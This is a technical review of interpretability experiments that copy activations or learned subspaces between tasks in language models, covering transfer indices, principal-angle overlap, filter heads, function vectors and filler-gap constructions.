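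Copying in the opposite direction, from the months question to an addition prompt, tests whether the variable was chosen correctly. If the model counted around a circle of twelve months, its state on the August question would contain 2, not 14. When Feucht and colleagues copied the state from the August question into an addition prompt, the predicted answer was 14. In over 60% of such cases, the model gave the predicted answer or one exactly 100 too high. The two tasks have different answer words, so if the copied state had contained the finished answer, the months prompt would have produced "14" and the addition prompt "February", but neither happened.

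A well-defined counterfactual doesn't show that two tasks share a variable. The answers to "Is the price within the bounds?" and "Is the sentence grammatical?" are each either true or false, so an experimenter can predict what should happen when one value is copied into the other, but that doesn't make the two the same variable.

A shared code also doesn't guarantee a portable value. Suppose both of Ana's questions use direction $u$, but European cities lie at its positive end during the language question and at its negative end during the continent question. Swapping the value along $u$ between two continent runs would work perfectly, but copying Cairo's value from a language run into a continent run would make the model answer "Europe". Differences in scale could cause a milder version of this problem. In Gemma, the fitted map from text to images shrank the differences between numbers to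 about 65% of their size.

In the months experiment, Feucht and colleagues copied the combined subspaces of the addition and months tasks, so the swap included directions they had learned on months. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the addition subspace alone would work on months questions.

### Common stored state

A network could also search the text for Ana's city again for each question, and write it along the same direction just before answering. It would pass both of the preceding tests. But the language answer and the continent answer would depend on two separately computed values rather than on one stored city, so editing the state at the end of the story would change neither answer.

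In language models of this kind, a token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the model's state for the story is the same whichever question follows. The experimenter can therefore test for a stored city by running the model on the story, changing the city at one site, and making two copies of the result. One copy continues with the language question and the other with the continent question, and both answers should change to match the new city.

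The edit has to be narrow. The whole vector from a Cairo story could contain separate values for language and continent, so copying it could change both answers even if the model doesn't use a shared city variable. It is more convincing if editing a subspace trained only on the language question also changes the continent answer correctly. It also matters whether the *same* edits succeed on both questions, because if each answer changes correctly after 80% of edits, both could do so after anywhere from 60% to 80% of them.

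The closest published experiment is in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assigned each word in the vocabulary of Anthropic's Claude models a direction in the residual stream, chosen for its average effect on whether the model produces that word now or later. In prompts about France's capital, language and continent, they then swapped the components along the "France" and "China" directions at every token and across a band of layers. The same swap made the model answer with China's capital, language and continent. Across sixteen such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength.

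In a second experiment, the researchers asked the model several questions about the same text. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" after a Spanish passage, the model named French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to. Across eight passages, the first two kinds of answer followed the swap almost every time, while the continuations were largely unaffected.

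These results come close to showing a common stored state, but Gurnee and colleagues repeated the edit in every run, and in the second experiment they applied it at the tokens of the question rather than the passage. They may therefore have changed what the model had already retrieved for each question. The results support a common code for reporting a language and reasoning about it, but they don't show whether the model reads one stored value to answer both questions.

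*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) reports a result pointing the other way. Qwen2.5-3B was given an object's colour and a rule that sent blue and green objects to one person and red and brown ones to another. Editing a subspace trained on the question "which colour?" always changed the reported colour and never changed the recipient. Editing a subspace trained on the recipient always changed the recipient, but also changed the colour in 32% of cases. The separation was weaker in Falcon3-3B, where editing the colour subspace changed the recipient in 49% of cases. The learned edits were largely separate even though both questions depend on the same colour in the prompt. However, the paper's standard site for edits in Qwen is layer 34 of 36, late enough that a shared value could already have split into two.

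### The transfer index

Whether a cross-task IIA of 0.83 is impressive depends on what a random subspace would score and on how well the subspace works on its own task. Steele and colleagues, who compared how a model represents what is true in a painting, a belief or the past, rescaled their scores accordingly:

$$\text{transfer index} = \frac{\text{cross} - \text{random}}{\text{within} - \text{random}}.$$

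"Cross" is the cross-task score, "random" is the random-subspace floor, and "within" is the within-task ceiling. With illustrative values of 0.83, 0.33 and 1.00, the index is (0.83 − 0.33)/(1.00 − 0.33), or about 0.75. This means the learned subspace's cross-task score is about three quarters of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

The ceiling here is the subspace's score on its own training task. Juan and colleagues instead use the score of a subspace trained directly on the test task, which can change the result considerably. Suppose the cross-task score is 0.60, the floor is 0.30, and the subspace scores 1.00 on its training task. The index is 0.43. But if a subspace trained on the test task reaches only 0.65, their version gives 0.86, because the transferred subspace does nearly as well as any that DAS can find on a task where swaps don't work very well. Their version seems better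 for judging whether two tasks share a variable, since all three numbers come from the same task, but it requires training another subspace.

The random subspace used for the floor must have the same rank as the subspace being tested and sit at the same layer and position. Even then it may be too easy to beat, because activations vary strongly along some directions and hardly at all along most others, so swapping an arbitrary subspace often changes almost nothing. Juan and colleagues therefore draw their random subspaces from the directions along which the test task's activations vary most. The index also becomes unstable when the floor and ceiling are close. With a floor of 0.40 and a ceiling of 0.45, an error of 0.02 in the cross-task score moves the index by 0.4.

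Researchers also set pass marks. Steele and colleagues decided before their experiments that an index of at least 0.7 would count as a unified mechanism, and *E10 — Cross-Task Overlap* treats a raw cross-task IIA above 0.8 as strong reuse. Neither number comes from theory. With a ceiling of 1.00, the two marks nearly coincide when the floor is 0.33, but on a yes-or-no task with a floor of 0.50, a raw score of 0.8 is an index of only 0.6. Fixing the mark in advance prevents researchers from choosing it to suit their results, but 0.71 is still not meaningfully different from 0.69. In two of the three models that Steele and colleagues tested, repeated runs landed on both sides of 0.7.

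### The transfer matrix

With more than two tasks, researchers train a subspace on each task, test each subspace on every task, and arrange the scores in a matrix. The invented example below uses three questions about Ana's story, which ask for her country, her continent and the relative she lives with.

| Trained on | Tested on country | Tested on continent | Tested on relative |
|---|---|---|---|
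| Country | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Continent | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Relative | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Random subspace | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The diagonal holds the within-task scores. The relative question is a control. The country subspace scores barely above the random floor on that question, so it does not simply carry all the information in the story.

The matrix is not symmetric. The country subspace transfers to the continent question with an index of 0.93, but the continent subspace transfers to the country question with an index of only 0.29. We would expect this if both questions used the same representation of places, because directions that distinguish all countries also distinguish continents, while a subspace trained on continents doesn't have to separate Portugal from Italy.

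Such an asymmetry does not always mean that one subspace contains the other, although *E10 — Cross-Task Overlap* interprets every one that way. In Gemma, subspaces trained on images recovered 58% of the possible effect on text, while subspaces trained on text recovered only 33% on images. All had 22 dimensions, and a subspace cannot contain a different one with the same number of dimensions. Juan and colleagues suggest that the smaller differences between numbers in image runs may contribute, but they don't claim to have found the cause. An asymmetry can also arise because DAS found a better subspace on one task than on the other.

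Averaging the whole matrix can hide differences between groups of task pairs. In the Gemma experiment, transfer averaged 77% between addition and subtraction within one format, and 46% between formats. The average over all twelve pairs, about 56%, describes neither group well.

### Overlap between subspaces

Once researchers have two learned subspaces, they can also compare them directly, without running the network. The usual tool is *principal angles*. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among the directions at right angles to the pair already chosen, and so on. With the learned directions as the columns of $P_A$ and $P_B$, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of $P_A^\top P_B$, a result that *JIVEAdapter* (2026) credits to Björck and Golub (1973). For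 two $k$-dimensional subspaces, the mean squared cosine is

$$O(A,B) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i = \frac{1}{k}\,\lVert P_A^\top P_B\rVert_F^2,$$

where the last term is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. It is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. For subspaces of different sizes, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) divides by the smaller dimension, so that a score of 1 means the smaller subspace lies inside the larger.

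*E10 — Cross-Task Overlap* defines overlap differently, as the dimension of the exact intersection divided by the smaller dimension. This works badly for learned subspaces. In four dimensions, let $A$ be spanned by the first two axes, and let $B$ be spanned by the first axis and the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0). They share one direction exactly, so the E10 overlap is 0.5, and the mean squared cosine is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68. Tilting $B$'s first direction by one degree towards the fourth axis leaves the mean squared cosine at 0.68 but reduces the E10 overlap to 0. Training always adds small errors like this, so the exact intersection of two low-dimensional learned subspaces is almost always zero, however similar they are.

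The mean squared cosine of two random $k$-dimensional subspaces in a $d$-dimensional space is $k/d$ on average. The squared components of a unit vector add up to 1, so a random direction has an average of $1/d$ on each of the $d$ axes and $k/d$ on any $k$ of them together. For four dimensions out of 5,120, this baseline is 0.00078. Angles can be misleading because even a large angle can mean far more overlap than chance. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found an average of 88.7 degrees between random subspaces in a stream of about 4,000 dimensions. In a stream of that size, two four-dimensional subspaces at 75 degrees have a mean squared cosine of 0.067, about 67 times the chance level of 0.001.

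However, overlap far above chance is common. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares subspaces that separate reckless from cautious advisers in medicine, finance, sports and programming. Their average overlap was 0.51, more than 600 times $k/d$. Control subspaces for writing style and topic had overlaps of 0.80 and 0.46.

You also can't tell from the overlap which directions affect the answer. Two ten-dimensional subspaces might share nine directions but differ in the one that carries the city, in which case the overlap would be at least 0.9 and the city would not transfer. If they had only the city direction in common, transfer would be perfect with an overlap of 0.1. Overlap is more useful for deciding where to intervene. Feucht and colleagues found that their subspaces for addition, months, weekdays and hours overlapped most in similar layers, then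 tested the connection by copying sums from one task into another.

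## Whole activations moved from one task's run into another's

In many transplant experiments, researchers copy whole vectors instead of learning a subspace, and rely on the choice of prompts to work out what the vectors carried. Ideally, the source prompt's answer, the base prompt's answer and the predicted answer are three different words. A whole vector also carries other information, such as the kind of task or the format of the prompt, and this affects many of the results.

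### Binding IDs

A model that reads "Ana lives in Lisbon. Omar lives in Cairo" has to keep track of who lives where. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that the model gives each pair an abstract tag, called a *binding ID*. The state at the name is a function $\Gamma_E(e,k)$ of the name $e$ and the binding ID $k$, and the state at the attribute is a function $\Gamma_A(a,k)$ of the attribute $a$ and the same $k$. To answer a question about Ana, the model retrieves the attribute whose binding ID matches hers.

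To test this, one can swap the states of "Lisbon" and "Cairo", so that each occupies the other's position. A model that went by position would now place Ana in Cairo. Feng and Steinhardt found that the model still places her in Lisbon, as expected if it goes by the tag, which moves with the city. They also constructed changes that alter the tag but not the city. These experiments take place within one short text, so they test how a model stores pairs and don't show whether different tasks use the stored pairs in the same way.

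Later researchers have treated the tag as an order number, with Ana and Lisbon as the first pair and Omar and Cairo as the second. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examines nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. Retrieval by order worked well for pairs near the beginning or end of the text but was unreliable in the middle. The models made up for this with two other mechanisms, one that finds the answer through the word paired with it and one that points to the answer directly. A transplant that moves only the order number could therefore work in a two-sentence story but fail in a long list.

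### Request-patching

In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) transplanted activations to move a whole question from one run of a model into another. They built ORION, a collection of 15 tasks from six domains: translation, factual recall, variable binding, pattern matching, code, and questions about stories. Every prompt combines a context with a request, and any request in a task makes sense with any context in that task.

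Variengien and Winsor used a method they call *request-patching*, in which they copied the residual stream at the last token from a source prompt's run into a base prompt's run, one layer at a time. Suppose the source prompt asks for the city in one story, and the base prompt asks for the main character's name in a different story, about Bob in Paris. If the copied state contains the request, the model should now answer "Paris", rather than "Bob" or the city in the source story.

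In Pythia-2.8b, copying the state from any layer before 13 changed nothing. At layers 15 and 16, the model gave the predicted answer as often as it answers ordinary questions correctly. From layer 27 on, it mostly gave the source's own answer. Variengien and Winsor suspect that the model works out what the question means before the jump in predicted answers between layers 14 and 15, at the tokens of the question, and then moves the result to the last token.

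They repeated the experiment on 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, using the 106 combinations of model and task in which the model was right more than 70% of the time. In 98 of them, copying the state at the best layer gave the predicted answer at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives to a correct answer. The method also worked across templates, such as when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the copied state does not depend closely on the prompt's wording or layout. The method failed mainly on pattern matching with random strings in the larger models, perhaps because the task is so simple.

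However, Variengien and Winsor always took both runs from the same ORION task. They never moved a request from a story question into a translation or coding prompt, so the 98 successes are not evidence that these tasks encode requests in the same way. In Llama 2 70B, the best layer was between 39 and 43 for every task, but the tasks could still encode requests differently at those layers.

No fixed set of components carries out the request, either. When Variengien and Winsor looked for the heads that write the answer in Pythia-2.8b, they found different ones for different stories. One head in layer 22 contributed to the answer when the city was Cusco, but not when it was another city. Still, the transplant seemed to trigger the model's normal way of retrieving the answer. The later heads and MLPs behaved almost as they did on an ordinary prompt with the same story and question, with differences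 below 12%.

### Filter heads

Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed whole-activation study in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*. They use prompts that give a list, such as "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen", and ask for the fruit. The condition an item has to meet, here "is a fruit", is called the *predicate*.

An attention head computes a *query* vector at the current token and a *key* vector at every earlier token, and takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys best match the query. Sen Sharma and colleagues noticed heads in some middle layers of Llama-70B that attend from the last token of the prompt to the matching item. They suspected that these heads' queries contain the predicate. To test this, they copied the queries from the fruit prompt into a run on a different list, say "Train, Plum, Scarf", with a question about vehicles.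 If the queries contain "is a fruit", the model should answer "Plum".

Copying the query of one head rarely changed the answer, because other heads compensated. The researchers therefore learned a mask over all the heads in the model. For head $j$, the intervention sets the query to

$$q_j \leftarrow m_j\,q_j^{\text{source}} + (1-m_j)\,q_j^{\text{base}},$$

where $m_j$ is 1 for the heads whose queries it copies and 0 for the rest. With $z_c$ as the network's score for item $c$ in a base list of $n$ items, and $t$ as the predicted item, training minimises

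$$-z_t + \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{c\neq t} z_c + \lambda\sum_j m_j.$$

The last term keeps the number of selected heads small. For the fruit-type questions, the procedure selected 79 heads, less than 2% of the total. The procedure learns which heads to use but doesn't learn directions within them, because it copies each selected head's query whole.

The success rate is the share of new examples in which the predicted item gets the highest score of all items in the base list. With the 79 heads it was 0.863, while copying the queries of 79 random heads never worked. The researchers then applied the same heads to questions about other properties. In each row of this table, the source and base prompts both ask about the same kind of property:

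| Property in the question | Llama-70B | Gemma-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Type of object | 0.863 | 0.824 |
| A person's profession | 0.836 | 0.770 |
| Country of a landmark | 0.576 | 0.410 |
| A person's nationality | 0.504 | 0.305 |
| Rhymes with a given word | 0.041 | 0.018 |

Part of the gap for landmarks and nationalities seems to come from the list items. When the prompt first told Llama to recall the nationality or country of each item, the scores rose to 0.625 for people and 0.670 for landmarks. A prefix of this kind had almost no effect on Gemma's rhyme scores, which stayed below 0.04. The tests include only prompts that Llama answers correctly, so it must find rhymes by some other means. Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that the 79 heads filter by meaning but not by sound or spelling.

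Several controls support the claim that the queries carry a predicate. The success rate was still 80% when the source list contained no fruit, so the transplants did not depend on the query containing "Peach" and matching it to the similar "Plum". Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" together made the model choose whichever item was a fruit or a vehicle in 65% of cases. Language also made little difference in Gemma, where transplants between any two of English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai succeeded in 76 to 85% of cases.

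To also test the keys, the researchers copied the fruit queries and swapped the keys of the predicted item and an unrelated one, such as the plum and the scarf. The model then chose the unrelated item in 432 of 552 cases, as expected if the keys describe the items.

When a transplant failed, the model sometimes chose the item at the same position as the source's answer, so the queries also carried information about the answer's position. Sen Sharma and colleagues reduced this effect by averaging the queries over several versions of the source list with the answer in different positions, which raised success rates by 7 to 10 points.

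### Transferring the heads and transferring the predicate

All of these questions ask the model to pick one item. Sen Sharma and colleagues also used prompts with lettered options and prompts that ask for the first match, the last match, the number of matches, or whether there is any match. They tested pairs of these six tasks and reported the results in two matrices. The first tests whether the same heads carry the predicate in both tasks. They found the heads on one task and then copied queries between two runs of the other, so only the choice of heads carried over. The second tests whether the predicate can be moved between tasks, by copying queries from one task's run into another's. If it can, a query from "find the fruit" inserted into "count the vehicles" should make the model count the fruits.

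Heads transferred well among the four tasks that select an item, with success rates of at least 70%, except that heads found on lettered options scored lower. Heads from these four tasks failed on counting, but heads found on counting worked somewhat on selection. Heads found on the task of deciding whether there is any match worked poorly even on that task.

The second matrix looked much like the first, with slightly lower scores, except for the first-match and last-match tasks. These two tasks provide the study's clearest evidence against portability, because they used the same heads as the other selection tasks and the queries worked well within each task, yet the predicate transferred poorly to other tasks. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that the predicate may be mixed up with information about the task. A query for "the first building" might combine "building" and "first" in a way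 that does not help with "find the building".

To test whether the model needs the heads, the researchers blocked them at the last token so that they could no longer bring in information from the list. Before this, the model answered all the test prompts correctly.

| Task | Heads found | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the match | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
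| Pick its letter | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| First match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Number of matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Any match? | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

To explain the asymmetry with counting, Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that counting uses part of the selection mechanism plus further components that they have not found. The table supports this only weakly. Blocking the counting heads lowered the score by about 10 points, so the model can mostly count without them.

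The smaller Llama-8B and Gemma-9B also have filter heads. Their success rates for object types were 0.826 and 0.856, close to those of the larger models, but transfer between tasks was somewhat weaker.

### When the question comes first

In the experiments above, the list comes before the question. When Sen Sharma and colleagues put the question first in both runs, the transplant almost never worked (0.055 in Gemma), although the models answer about 99% of these prompts correctly in either order.

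If the prompt asks for a fruit before giving the list, the model can check each item as it reads and store the result with the item, as a kind of "match" flag. At the end it only has to find the flagged item, so a new predicate in the final query makes little difference. If the list comes first, the model can't set flags, because the prompt hasn't yet specified what to look for.

To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the states of every list item with states of the same words from neutral text, which removes any flags. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came before the list, but stayed at 96% when it came after. To plant a flag, they then ran the same list after several different questions and took each item's states from one of these runs. One item's states came from a run in which it was the correct answer, and every other item's states came from a run in which that item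 was wrong. They also replaced the state at the end of the prompt with one from a run with yet another question. When they did this in the early to middle layers, the model consistently chose the flagged item, although neither the base question nor the copied one asked for it. When the question came after the list, planted flags had almost no effect.

The two mechanisms are not mutually exclusive. In Llama, queries from question-first prompts still worked in 39.8% of cases when the researchers inserted them into question-last prompts, so the model encodes the predicate in both kinds of prompt. The template result for request-patching therefore looks less general, since only about a third of the prompts in that test put the question first.

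### Intermediate values in composed functions

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, transplanted a value that the model computes on the way to an answer, rather than a predicate or request that tells the model what to do. They wrote two-step tasks as $g(f(x))$. In one task, $f$ gives the opposite of a word and $g$ translates that opposite into Spanish, so "bogus" becomes "authentic" and then "auténtico". A second task uses the same $f$ but translates into German, so "philosophical" becomes "practical" and then "praktisch".

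Copying the value of $f$ from the German run into the Spanish one should produce "práctico". To choose which state to copy, Khandelwal and Pavlick used the *logit lens*, which takes a state from an earlier layer and converts it to word scores in the same way the network converts its final state. They copied the state in which the English opposite showed up most strongly.

In Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters, the average score of the predicted answer rose by 0.20, so the copied state did carry the intermediate word. But the score of the source's own answer, such as "praktisch", rose by 0.24, so the copied state probably also contained the German answer or an instruction to answer in German. The score of the base's original answer fell by 0.95, much more than the predicted answer's score rose.

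The effects were smaller for other pairs of tasks, such as naming the headquarters and naming the chief executive of the company behind a product, which share the company as an intermediate value. In arithmetic, copying activations from "add 10, then double" into "add 100, then double" mainly made the source run's final answer more likely.

Some tasks may have no intermediate value to transplant. When Llama gave the birth year of a film's director, the logit lens showed no trace of the director's name. The logit lens can miss a variable that the model stores in another form, but the transplant results are consistent with its readings. On the company tasks, transplants had larger effects in examples where the lens showed an intermediate value than in examples where it did not.

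### Inferring an answer and wording it

In *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) had earlier separated working out an answer from putting it into words, two steps that almost every task involves. Their prompts showed a few solved examples and then a new case, usually about whether one sentence follows from another. The examples used the labels "true" and "false" in some prompts and arbitrary pairs in others, such as "cat" for true and "dog" for false.

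The researchers copied the state at the last token from a source run, with the labels "true" and "false", into a base run, with the labels "cat" and "dog" and different sentences. If the source's answer was "true" and the base's was "dog", they predicted that the base's answer would change to "cat". In Gemma-7B, the base's answer usually stayed the same when they copied the state at layers 1 to 17. At layers 18 to 20, at least 70% of answers changed to the predicted label for nearly all label pairs. From layer 21 on, the source's own label, such as "true", gradually replaced the predicted one. They found similar patterns in three other models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and with film reviews and news topics.

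Tao and colleagues tested whether the copied state contained an answer or only the source's sentences, from which the base run could have solved the problem again. They gave the source run a different task on the same kind of sentence pairs, such as detecting a negation, while the base run's task was still to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. In all but one setting, the base run gave the source's answer clearly more often than the 50% expected by chance, although the rates and the layers where copying worked best varied considerably between tasks. The source run had therefore already computed an answer.

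Both runs used "true" and "false" in this control, so a copied answer word would also have counted as a success. The evidence against copying is that the success rates began to rise at the same layers where "true" could still become "cat". Even so, a "yes" from negation detection that works as a "yes" about entailment looks more like a general positive answer than a shared representation of how two sentences are related. Tao and colleagues do not claim that the model represents entailment as such.

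### Function vectors and concept vectors

When a prompt shows pairs such as "hot, cold" and "big, small", a few attention heads produce outputs that cause the model to give opposites. The sum of these outputs is a *function vector*, and adding it to another run can make the model perform the same task. These heads are mostly different from the filter heads described above, since the top 79 heads of each kind in Llama-70B have only 7 in common.

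Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) asked in *Causality ≠ Invariance* whether a task has the same function vector in every format. They used seven relations, including opposites, synonyms and plurals, and presented each as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. They scrambled the examples in a prompt, so that "house" went with "cold" and "eagle" with "small", and replaced one attention head's output with its average from intact prompts. They took the function vector from the heads that did most to restore the correct answer.

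In four models from the Llama and Qwen families, the function vector for a relation in open questions was almost at right angles to the vector for the same relation in multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors for different relations in the same kind of format pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.90. The format accounts for much more of the vector than the relation does.

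The researchers then looked for heads whose outputs are similar whenever the relation is the same, even if the format differs. They call the sum of these heads' outputs a *concept vector*. In all four models, none of the top five heads of one kind were among the top five of the other.

To check that function-vector heads do not stand out merely because the search stayed within one format, they also copied head outputs between formats. The table shows the largest average gain in the probability of the correct answer from any single head in Llama 3.1 70B:

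| Source format | Into open English | Into open French | Into multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open English | – | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Open French | 0.41 | – | 0.01 |
| Multiple choice | 0.23 | 0.12 | – |

The best heads again overlapped with the function-vector heads and never with the concept-vector heads. Transfer into multiple choice almost completely failed. It is unclear how much the change of format contributed, because a single head's output might have little effect on a multiple-choice prompt even if it came from another multiple-choice prompt. Head outputs from multiple-choice prompts did help with open questions, so two vectors can be almost at right angles and still share a part that matters for the answer.

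Adding the vectors to a new prompt shows what other information they contain. One prompt mixed examples of opposites with translations into French and then gave "salty". Without intervention, the model favoured the French translation. Adding a function vector for opposites taken from English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The function vector from French questions raised the probability of the beginnings of French opposites, and the one from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Concept vectors from the English, French and multiple-choice questions all raised the probability of "sweet", by 49, 54 and 35 points respectively.

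However, concept vectors were ineffective when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. They can strengthen a task that is already present but don't seem to start one. So the vectors that drive the answer differ between formats, while concept vectors, which stay the same, have little effect on their own.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* describes heads that come closer to having both properties. Through the logit lens, their outputs resemble a description of the task, such as "cities" when the prompt asks for a capital. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of these *lexical task heads* were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or a few examples. The researchers averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts to remove specific answers, then inserted them at various strengths into the model's runs on bare prompts such as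 "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not help the model name the capital, even though related tasks share some of the heads.

These heads matter much more for some tasks than for others. Across 17 simple tasks, the transplants recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance. In the tasks with the lowest recovery, most of the information about the task must reach the answer in another way. Function vectors may supply some of it, but mostly different heads produce them when the prompt gives instructions than when it gives examples.

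## Learned subspaces applied to tasks they were not trained on

Copying a whole vector from one task to another also copies information about the prompt's format, and often the finished answer. Swapping only a learned subspace avoids most of this, because the base run keeps everything outside that subspace. Several groups have taken subspaces that DAS learned on one task and applied them unchanged to others. Much of this work concerns grammar, where linguists had already proposed which kinds of sentence share a structure.

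### Seven English constructions with a gap

In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked" but comes at the start of the clause, so nothing follows the verb. Linguists call "who" the *filler* and the empty place after "liked" the *gap*. The sentence can end after "liked" because it has a filler. "I know that the man liked" has no filler, so it still needs an object such as "him".

*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tested whether language models handle this dependency in the same way across seven constructions. The table shows the start of each sentence, with the expected next word or punctuation mark in brackets.

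| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question after "know" | I know who the man liked [.] | I know that the man liked [him] |
| Embedded question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked [.] | I wonder if the man liked [him] |
| Direct question | Who did the man like [?] | Did the man like [him] |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked [was] | The boy and the man liked [him] |
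| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked [.] | It was clear that the man liked [the boy] |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked [was] | That the man liked [it] |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked [.] | Actually, the man liked [the boy] |

Linguistic theories largely agree that these constructions share many properties. But questions and clefts also have their own peculiarities, so a model could have learned them separately.

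The high-level variable is whether the sentence contains a filler. It has only two values, so Boguraev and colleagues used DAS with a single direction. They trained a separate direction for every layer and word position from the filler onwards, in Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They built the test sentences from the test construction's own templates, so only the direction carried over from training. The experiment tests for a shared code.

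Instead of IIA, the researchers used a score called ODDS, which measures how far the swap moves the model from the base's next word towards the source's. Let $y_b$ and $y_s$ be these two words, $p$ the model's probabilities before the swap and $p^*$ its probabilities afterwards. For one pair of sentences,

$$\mathrm{ODDS} = \log\frac{p(y_b)}{p(y_s)} + \log\frac{p^*(y_s)}{p^*(y_b)}.$$

Suppose the swap changes the probability of "him" from 0.20 to 0.03 and that of the full stop from 0.02 to 0.30. The fractions 0.20/0.02 and 0.30/0.03 both equal 10, whose natural logarithm is 2.3, so the ODDS is 2.3 + 2.3 = 4.6. If the swap has no effect, the two logarithms cancel and the ODDS is 0.

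ODDS measures shifts that are too small to change the answer, which IIA misses. But a high ODDS doesn't guarantee a new answer. An ODDS of 6 means that the relative odds of the two words changed by a factor of about 400, so if "him" had been a thousand times more likely than the other word, it would still be more likely. The researchers averaged the score over the test sentences and then took the highest average across layers at each position, which they call MAX ODDS.

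They trained directions in two ways. *Single-source training* uses one construction. *Leave-one-out training* uses all the constructions except one, which then serves as the test. Each construction also came in two versions, one where the missing object is a person ("who the man liked") and one where it is a thing ("what the man built"). From the regression that Boguraev and colleagues fitted to the leave-one-out results of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, one can work out the typical MAX ODDS in each case:

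| Position of the swap | Trained construction, same type of object | New construction, same type | Trained construction, other type | New construction, other type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 4.04 | 1.98 | 1.16 | 0.54 |
| "the" | 3.97 | 2.45 | 2.55 | 1.83 |
| Noun | 2.99 | 1.95 | 1.59 | 0.95 |
| Verb | 11.55 | 10.83 | 7.09 | 6.77 |

At the verb, the directions worked almost as well on a new construction as on the ones they came from. At the filler they worked about half as well, perhaps because the model's representation there is still tied to particular words. Changing a person to a thing weakened their effect at the verb much more than changing the construction did, even though linguists don't usually think this distinction affects the structure. Boguraev and colleagues compare this to the "lexical boost" in human language, where people are more likely to reuse the structure of a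 sentence they have heard if the words also match. The answer words also change, from "him" to "it", so another possible reason is that the learned direction partly encodes a preference for particular words.

Two control tasks test how specific the directions are. The first is subject-verb agreement, as in "The boy that the man liked [is]" and "The boys that the man liked [are]", which, like the filler-gap sentences, connects words some distance apart but has no filler or gap. The second uses the same answer words as the filler-gap sentences, but the verb alone determines which one is correct, as in "Last night some man ran [.]" and "Yesterday that boy liked [him]". In single-clause sentences, all four filler-gap conditions scored significantly higher than both controls at every position.

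At the verb, the second control is evidence against the idea that the direction only promotes full stops over pronouns. But it provides little evidence about the earlier positions. "Last night" and "Yesterday" don't indicate which verb will follow, so no swap at those words could change the answer, whatever the direction represents.

### Source and sink constructions

With single-source training, each construction has its own directions, which can be tested on all the others. Boguraev and colleagues treat the resulting matrix as a network, with links from training constructions to test constructions. They call a construction a *source* if its directions work on many others and a *sink* if directions from many others work on it. (This meaning of "source" is unrelated to the source run.)

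Rare constructions tended to be sinks, and common ones tended, less strongly, to be sources. In 16,622 sentences from the web, the researchers counted 504 relative clauses, 308 embedded questions, 82 direct questions, 20 clefts, 6 pseudo-clefts and 6 topicalizations. Transfer into pseudo-clefts was particularly strong. The researchers suggest that common constructions appear often enough in training for a model to learn a reliable mechanism for each, and that the model reuses those mechanisms for similar but rarer constructions.

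Two constructions do not follow the pattern. Relative clauses are a poor source despite being the most common construction, and topicalization is a poor sink despite being rare. Boguraev and colleagues explain both exceptions by how these constructions differ from the others. Relative clauses are the only ones that attach to a noun, and topicalization is the only one whose filler is a full phrase, such as "the boy", in first position. Their regressions show more transfer between constructions that match in such respects. But with only seven constructions, it is hard to test this explanation independently of the exceptions that prompted it.

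Transfer from one clause to two was weak. The researchers took directions trained on sentences like "I know who the man liked" and applied them to sentences like "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". Scores were above chance up to "nurse", but this is little evidence of transfer because nothing up to that point shows that a second clause is coming. Scores dropped at "said" and recovered gradually until "liked", where they were clearly above chance again. The training sentences never had verbs like "said" at that position, so the drop may reflect unfamiliar words as well as a different mechanism.

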